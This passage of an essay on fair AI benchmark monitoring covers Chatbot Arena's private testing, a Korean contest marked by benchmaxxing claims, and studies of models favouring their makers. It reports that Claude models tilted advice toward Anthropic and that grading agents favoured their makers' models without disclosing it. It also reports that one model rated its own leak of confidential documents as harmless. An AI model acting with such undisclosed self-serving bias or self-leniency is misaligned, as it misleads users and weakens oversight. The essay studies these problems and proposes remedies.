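The dates don't support the conclusion that BridgeMind was right all along. Okoth's article appeared on 13 April. If BridgeMind retested the model in the two days before that, the retest came after Anthropic had reversed the first two changes and before it made the third. Anthropic also said its API was never affected. Outsiders have to take that on trust, although the company had little to gain from admitting three faults and hiding a fourth.

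Anthropic also gives monitors some credit in its account. Its own tests had not reproduced the problems at first, and it thanked users who posted "specific, reproducible examples".

### Private testing on Chatbot Arena

LMArena runs Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard on which visitors compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The votes produce a score similar to a chess rating. In April 2025 researchers led by Cohere, an AI company with models on the leaderboard, argued in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that Arena's rules favoured a few large companies. These companies could privately test many variants of a model and release only the best. Meta had tested 27 variants. The paper also estimated that Google had received 19.2% of Arena's data and OpenAI 20.4%, which companies can use to improve their models.

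Picking the highest-scoring of many variants raises the score by luck. If 27 variants are equally good and chance typically moves each one's score by 10 points, the highest score will be about 20 points too high on average.

Arena replied that this advantage fades, because new votes keep updating the published score after release. If the variant had 2,000 votes in private testing, roughly half of the 20 points would remain after another 2,000, and about 2 points after another 18,000. Arena estimated the real effect at around 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. It said the paper's figure of more than 100 came from a simulation with an arbitrarily chosen amount of random variation.

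Arena seems to be right that the advantage is modest and temporary. But a model gets most of its publicity in the week it comes out, when the advantage is largest. Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, complained that Arena's first response had skipped the problem of companies choosing their best result and quietly withdrawing the others. In its longer reply, Arena promised that if a company had tested more than ten variants in parallel, it would label the model's score "provisional" until the model had collected 2,000 new votes.

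They also disagreed about access. Arena said its testing policy had been public since March 2024 and open to every provider. It also said Cohere had tested nine models before release in 2025, two to three times as many as OpenAI or xAI. However, a company with more models and staff can submit more variants under the same policy.

Another disagreement was probably about definitions. Arena objected to the paper's figure of 8.8% for open-source models and gave 40.9% for open models. Arena's figure includes "open-weight" models such as Llama, whose makers release the weights but not everything else, while the paper counts these separately from fully open-source models.

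Cohere had a commercial interest in the outcome, and its researchers had learned about private testing while submitting the company's own models. That is a good reason to check their numbers but not to ignore them, since the complaint led Arena to promise clearer rules for everyone.

### A Korean contest and a revised index

Artificial Analysis became part of a political argument in August 2026. South Korea's government was holding a contest to develop home-grown AI models, and the Intelligence Index counted for 25 of the 100 points in the second round. The Korea Times' *Motif challenges national AI model project after elimination* (2026) reports that Motif, a small company, was eliminated despite scoring 47 on the index, against 37 for Upstage, 35 for SK Telecom and 31 for LG AI Research.

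The ministry said that Motif had done worse on usability. Kim (2026) reported in *Reason for AAII No. 1 Motif's Elimination* that the ministry would not release detailed scores, saying that small differences might be misinterpreted and harm the companies. Motif formally objected and asked for the scores and a reassessment, but said it was not trying to get back into the contest.

Meanwhile, people in the industry suspected some contestants of "benchmaxxing", or training a model to score well on particular tests without making it much more useful. Seo (2026) reports in *'독파모 탈락' 모티프 대표 '벤치맥싱 아니다' 항변* that the data company AfterQuery said it had been Motif's only data partner and advertised the model's results on several tests, two of which were then in the index. Motif's chief executive replied that the company had bought the data to improve the model at practical tasks, and that the higher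 scores were a result.

Artificial Analysis told ZDNet Korea, in *독파모 '벤치맥싱' 논란에 AAII 입장* (2026), that it looks for signs of such training in models' answers, reasoning, logs and score patterns. It did not disclose whether it had ever found any or what it would do if it did. At the ministry's request, it reviewed the contest results and reported no evidence of systematic memorisation or overfitting. An industry source objected in another article by Seo (2026), *과기정통부, '벤치맥싱' 논란에 독파모 3차 평가 보완 검토*, that Artificial Analysis sees only what a model returns through the API. The objection is fair, because reviewing answers can reveal suspicious patterns but can't establish what data a company trained on.

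On 4 September, about two weeks after Motif's elimination, Artificial Analysis released version 4.2 of the index, which raised the weight of private test material from 20% to 40% to make the index harder to game. Version 4.3, released three days later, replaced one of the two tests advertised by AfterQuery and upgraded the other.

George Cameron, a co-founder of Artificial Analysis, denied that the revision had anything to do with Motif. He told Jang (2026), in *한국 온 조지 카메론 AA 창업자*, that the company had been increasing the share of private tests for some time and applied the same method to every model. The September announcement likewise said the company had been working on a larger revision for months and had held back updates to keep the index stable during major launches.

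The timing looks suspicious, as almost any date would have in a month with a contest, a scandal and several new models. Version 4.2 also dropped a science test that the best models had largely mastered, a change with no obvious connection to Motif. Cameron's explanation is therefore plausible, but outsiders can't verify it without a plan that Artificial Analysis published before the dispute.

A change in method can affect providers unequally even when it applies to all of them. On 3 September OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ranked below Meta's Muse Spark 1.3. The next day, under the new version, Astra ranked second overall. The announcement names the new leaders and explains each change, but its list of key results doesn't show which models gained or lost because of the new method. The smaller August update had named the model that gained most. A table of old and new scores for every model would have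 shown who benefited and whether Motif's score fell more than those of its Korean rivals.

### Does Claude favour its maker?

Disputes about favouritism can also concern the models' own answers. *Value Leakage* (Betley, Treutlein and colleagues, 2026), a study from the research group Truthful AI, tested whether models' preferences affect answers that ought to be neutral. In one task, a user says they might invest in a named AI company and asks how likely the "AI bubble" is to burst within five years. Claude Opus 4.8 gave a lower probability when the company was Anthropic than when it was OpenAI. OpenAI's model showed no preference for OpenAI, and Google's Gemini leaned slightly against Google.

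The team released its data and code, and a commenter on a discussion forum had Claude Code reanalyse the results for Opus 4.8. The reanalysis raised doubts about whether Claude was judging its maker's rivals more harshly. Claude's estimates were as low for Google as for Anthropic. Gemini also gave its lowest estimate for Anthropic, and naming Anthropic in the prompt, rather than no company, shifted Gemini's estimates in the same direction as Claude's and by most of the same amount. Because a competitor's model reacted much as Claude did, something other than loyalty may explain the result.

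The commenter also objected that the study had used only three wordings of the question. The gap between Anthropic and OpenAI varied about fivefold among them. If those three are treated as a sample of all possible wordings, a gap this large would appear by chance about 15% of the time. Collecting thousands of responses to the same three wordings can't remove that uncertainty. The commenter suggested using twenty wordings with fewer responses to each, at the same cost.

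Treutlein agreed that twenty wordings would have been better for measuring this variation, but defended the conclusion. Models sometimes read the question as being about the named company's prospects. This explains Gemini's result but not all of Claude's, because Claude models also favoured Anthropic in less ambiguous tasks. In one, an engineer with an interesting job has a better-paid but duller offer from another company, and asks for research on how much interesting work matters. When the offer came from Anthropic, 50% of Claude Fable 5's responses cited a paper on how employees can make a dull job more meaningful, compared with 15% when the engineer was thinking of leaving Anthropic.

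For now, it seems likely that Claude sometimes favours its maker. The job task is stronger evidence of this than the bubble question, which does little to show it on its own. Checking whether Gemini and GPT also speak more warmly of offers from Anthropic, as the commenter suggested, would make the job task stronger evidence still.

Betley and colleagues disclosed another possible source of unfairness, which can arise without any scoring errors. They developed most of their tasks by trying them on Claude models first, and kept tasks partly because Claude showed a bias on them. They warn that this may make Claude look worse than its rivals, and they warn against using the results as a ranking.

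### AI graders and their makers

If models favour their makers in ordinary answers, they may also do so when grading. Betley and colleagues tested this with four answers to each question, all written by the same model. They attached the names of two Anthropic models and two OpenAI models at random and asked a programming agent to pick the best answer. A fair grader would pick each name 25% of the time.

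Claude Code and OpenAI's agent, Codex, both preferred answers labelled with the names of more capable models. They also showed a weaker preference for models from their own makers. On a set of mathematical proofs, Claude Code chose answers labelled as Claude Opus 3 in 37% of cases and answers labelled as GPT-4o in 26%. Codex favoured answers labelled as GPT-4o on everyday questions but not on the proofs. Neither agent told the user that the names had influenced its choices.

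Asking for a fair assessment removed the bias in Claude Code but not in Codex. Telling the agents to load only the questions and answers removed it in both. It is therefore safest to delete the names before the grader sees the file.

Hiding names may not be enough to prevent bias, because a model can respond to familiar writing. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) summarise earlier research as showing that models favour their own output and that of similar models. In their experiments, models judged their own work more leniently when it had appeared as theirs earlier in the same conversation. Simply telling a model that it was the author had little effect. Monitors should therefore start a new conversation for each grading request and avoid having a model grade its own work.

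The evidence doesn't single out one company's models as biased. In *Self-Promotion in LLM Recommendations*, Dubash and Friedler (2026) asked models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to rank AI products. On average, the models placed their own company's products 0.2 positions higher than test results justified, and OpenAI's models did this most. Yet OpenAI's models had shown no favouritism on the bubble and job questions, so a monitor has to test its own grader on its own task, for instance by swapping the names on identical answers.

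Another remedy is to use graders from several companies. For its test of office work, Artificial Analysis uses panels of three models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and one of the three decides each check. This spreads any favouritism across those companies but still leaves others at a disadvantage. If each grader added 3 points to its own maker's scores and decided a third of the checks, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google would each gain 1 point, while Meta and Motif would gain nothing.

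For three other tests, Artificial Analysis switched in August to a single OpenAI grader that agreed well with human judgments. Even a grader that agrees with people 98% of the time could make all its mistakes in favour of one company, so a monitor should report the agreement separately for each provider.

### When a provider pays the monitor

A monitor that takes money from a provider has a reason to go easy on it. Funding can also skew corrections even when everyone is honest, because the funder may have better access to the test. OpenAI, which funded FrontierMath, could use its exclusive access to some problems to spot a wrong answer key that cost its own model points, while its rivals could not check those problems.

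A monitor can have ties to a provider that don't involve money. Cameron's interview about the Korean contest took place after an event at LG's research campus, and LG's AI laboratory was one of Motif's competitors. There is no evidence that this influenced the index, which gave LG the lowest score of the four. But Artificial Analysis would have avoided the question of influence by publishing a list of its commercial relationships and events.

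A tie to a provider does not reliably predict whether findings will favour it. Two of the four people who wrote *Self-Attribution Bias* work at Anthropic, yet the study reports that the company's Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated its own leak of confidential documents as harmless after rating the same action as highly risky in a new conversation. A monitor that wants to prove its independence might even judge its funder too harshly.

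Disclosure should cover money, free access to models, and any early look at the questions. This helps readers see where to be careful, but it doesn't correct errors by itself. Someone with no ties to the funder should decide disputed scores that affect it.

### Rules for even-handed correction

When one provider complains, the monitor should check whether the same fault affected the others. This works well for shared bugs. If provider B's competitor complained about the apostrophes, rechecking every provider's responses would find all 150 missed refusals. But the check doesn't remove the bias from one-sided reporting. In the earlier example, the complaining provider would still be at +0.7, because nobody has a reason to look at the 45 scores that wrongly favour it.

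Random audits address that problem. The monitor picks scores at random, in equal numbers for each provider, and checks them whether or not anyone has complained. If it checked 20 of the complaining provider's 100 scores after the corrections, it would expect to find about nine errors in the provider's favour and two against, a clear warning to check the rest. Audits should also cover the questions and answer keys, since Stanford University's *Researchers work to squash 'fantastic bugs' hidden in AI benchmarks* (2025) reports that about 5% of the benchmarks a team reviewed could have serious flaws. Audits take time, and a small monitor may manage only a few dozen checks per report, but even those can reveal a large imbalance.

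People who settle complaints need blinding as much as AI graders do. Whoever decides whether a disputed answer is a refusal should see it without the provider's name, mixed with similar answers from other providers. Sometimes the text itself reveals the provider, for example when a chatbot introduces itself. The monitor can mask such phrases in the grading copy and keep the original intact.

Corrections should also get the same prominence whether they raise or lower a model's score. A monitor that posts "Model A is worse than we thought" to all its followers and puts "Model A is better than we thought" in a change log misleads people even if both statements are true. The simplest safeguard is to set a threshold in advance, such as any change of 2 points or any change in rank, and announce every correction that meets it in the same place as the original claim.

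Finally, the monitor can keep a public count of corrections for each provider, showing the direction of each correction and who found the error. In the earlier example, the complaining provider would have eight upward corrections for every downward one. An uneven count doesn't prove selective reporting, because a fault such as the apostrophe bug can affect one provider far more than another. But if random audits find errors evenly in both directions and a provider complains only about errors that hurt it, its complaints are probably selective.

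### Correcting at once or waiting

Rechecking every model takes time, and meanwhile the monitor knows that a published score is wrong. Suppose two models both solve 60% of a set of programming problems, but a time limit rejects some slow, correct answers and both score 55%. These scores are too low, but they correctly show that the models are equal. If one provider complains and the monitor immediately corrects only that provider's score, readers will see 60% against 55% and wrongly conclude that one model is better.

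Waiting is unfair in a different way if the fault affected only the provider that complained. Its model would stay too low in the ranking for weeks, perhaps during a product launch or a competition for a government contract, even though the monitor already knew the correct figure.

The best compromise is to warn readers at once, as Epoch AI did with FrontierMath, and suspend the ranking until the recheck is complete. The monitor can include the favoured provider's corrected score in the warning if it adds that the other scores may change too. It should also announce a deadline, say two weeks, so that the recheck doesn't become an excuse for never publishing an embarrassing correction. If it misses the deadline, it can publish the scores it has checked and mark the rest as unchecked.

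A monitor doesn't need to wait to correct a claim that involves no comparison. If it wrongly reported that a chatbot gave voters a false deadline, it should withdraw the claim immediately.

### Whether to name the provider that benefited

Some monitors may prefer not to say which provider gained from an error. A sentence such as "this mistake helped OpenAI" can make readers suspect a motive, especially if OpenAI also funds the monitor. Most errors are accidents, and a monitor that expects accusations each time may become slower to admit its mistakes.

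Readers who compared two providers need to know which one the error favoured. They can usually work this out from the old and new scores, so omitting it from the correction mainly inconveniences people who don't do the arithmetic. The omission also makes the monitor look evasive when a journalist does the calculation.

A correction notice can show the direction of an error without suggesting intent by giving its effect on each provider's figures. For the apostrophe bug, it could read: "Our program missed 150 of Provider B's refusals and none of Provider A's. B's refusal rate rises from 5% to 20%, and A's stays at 20%." This is also more accurate than writing that the bug "helped" B, since a low refusal rate is good for political questions and bad for requests for help building weapons. If B funds the monitor, the notice should also include that fact and the name of whoever outside the monitor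 checked the correction.
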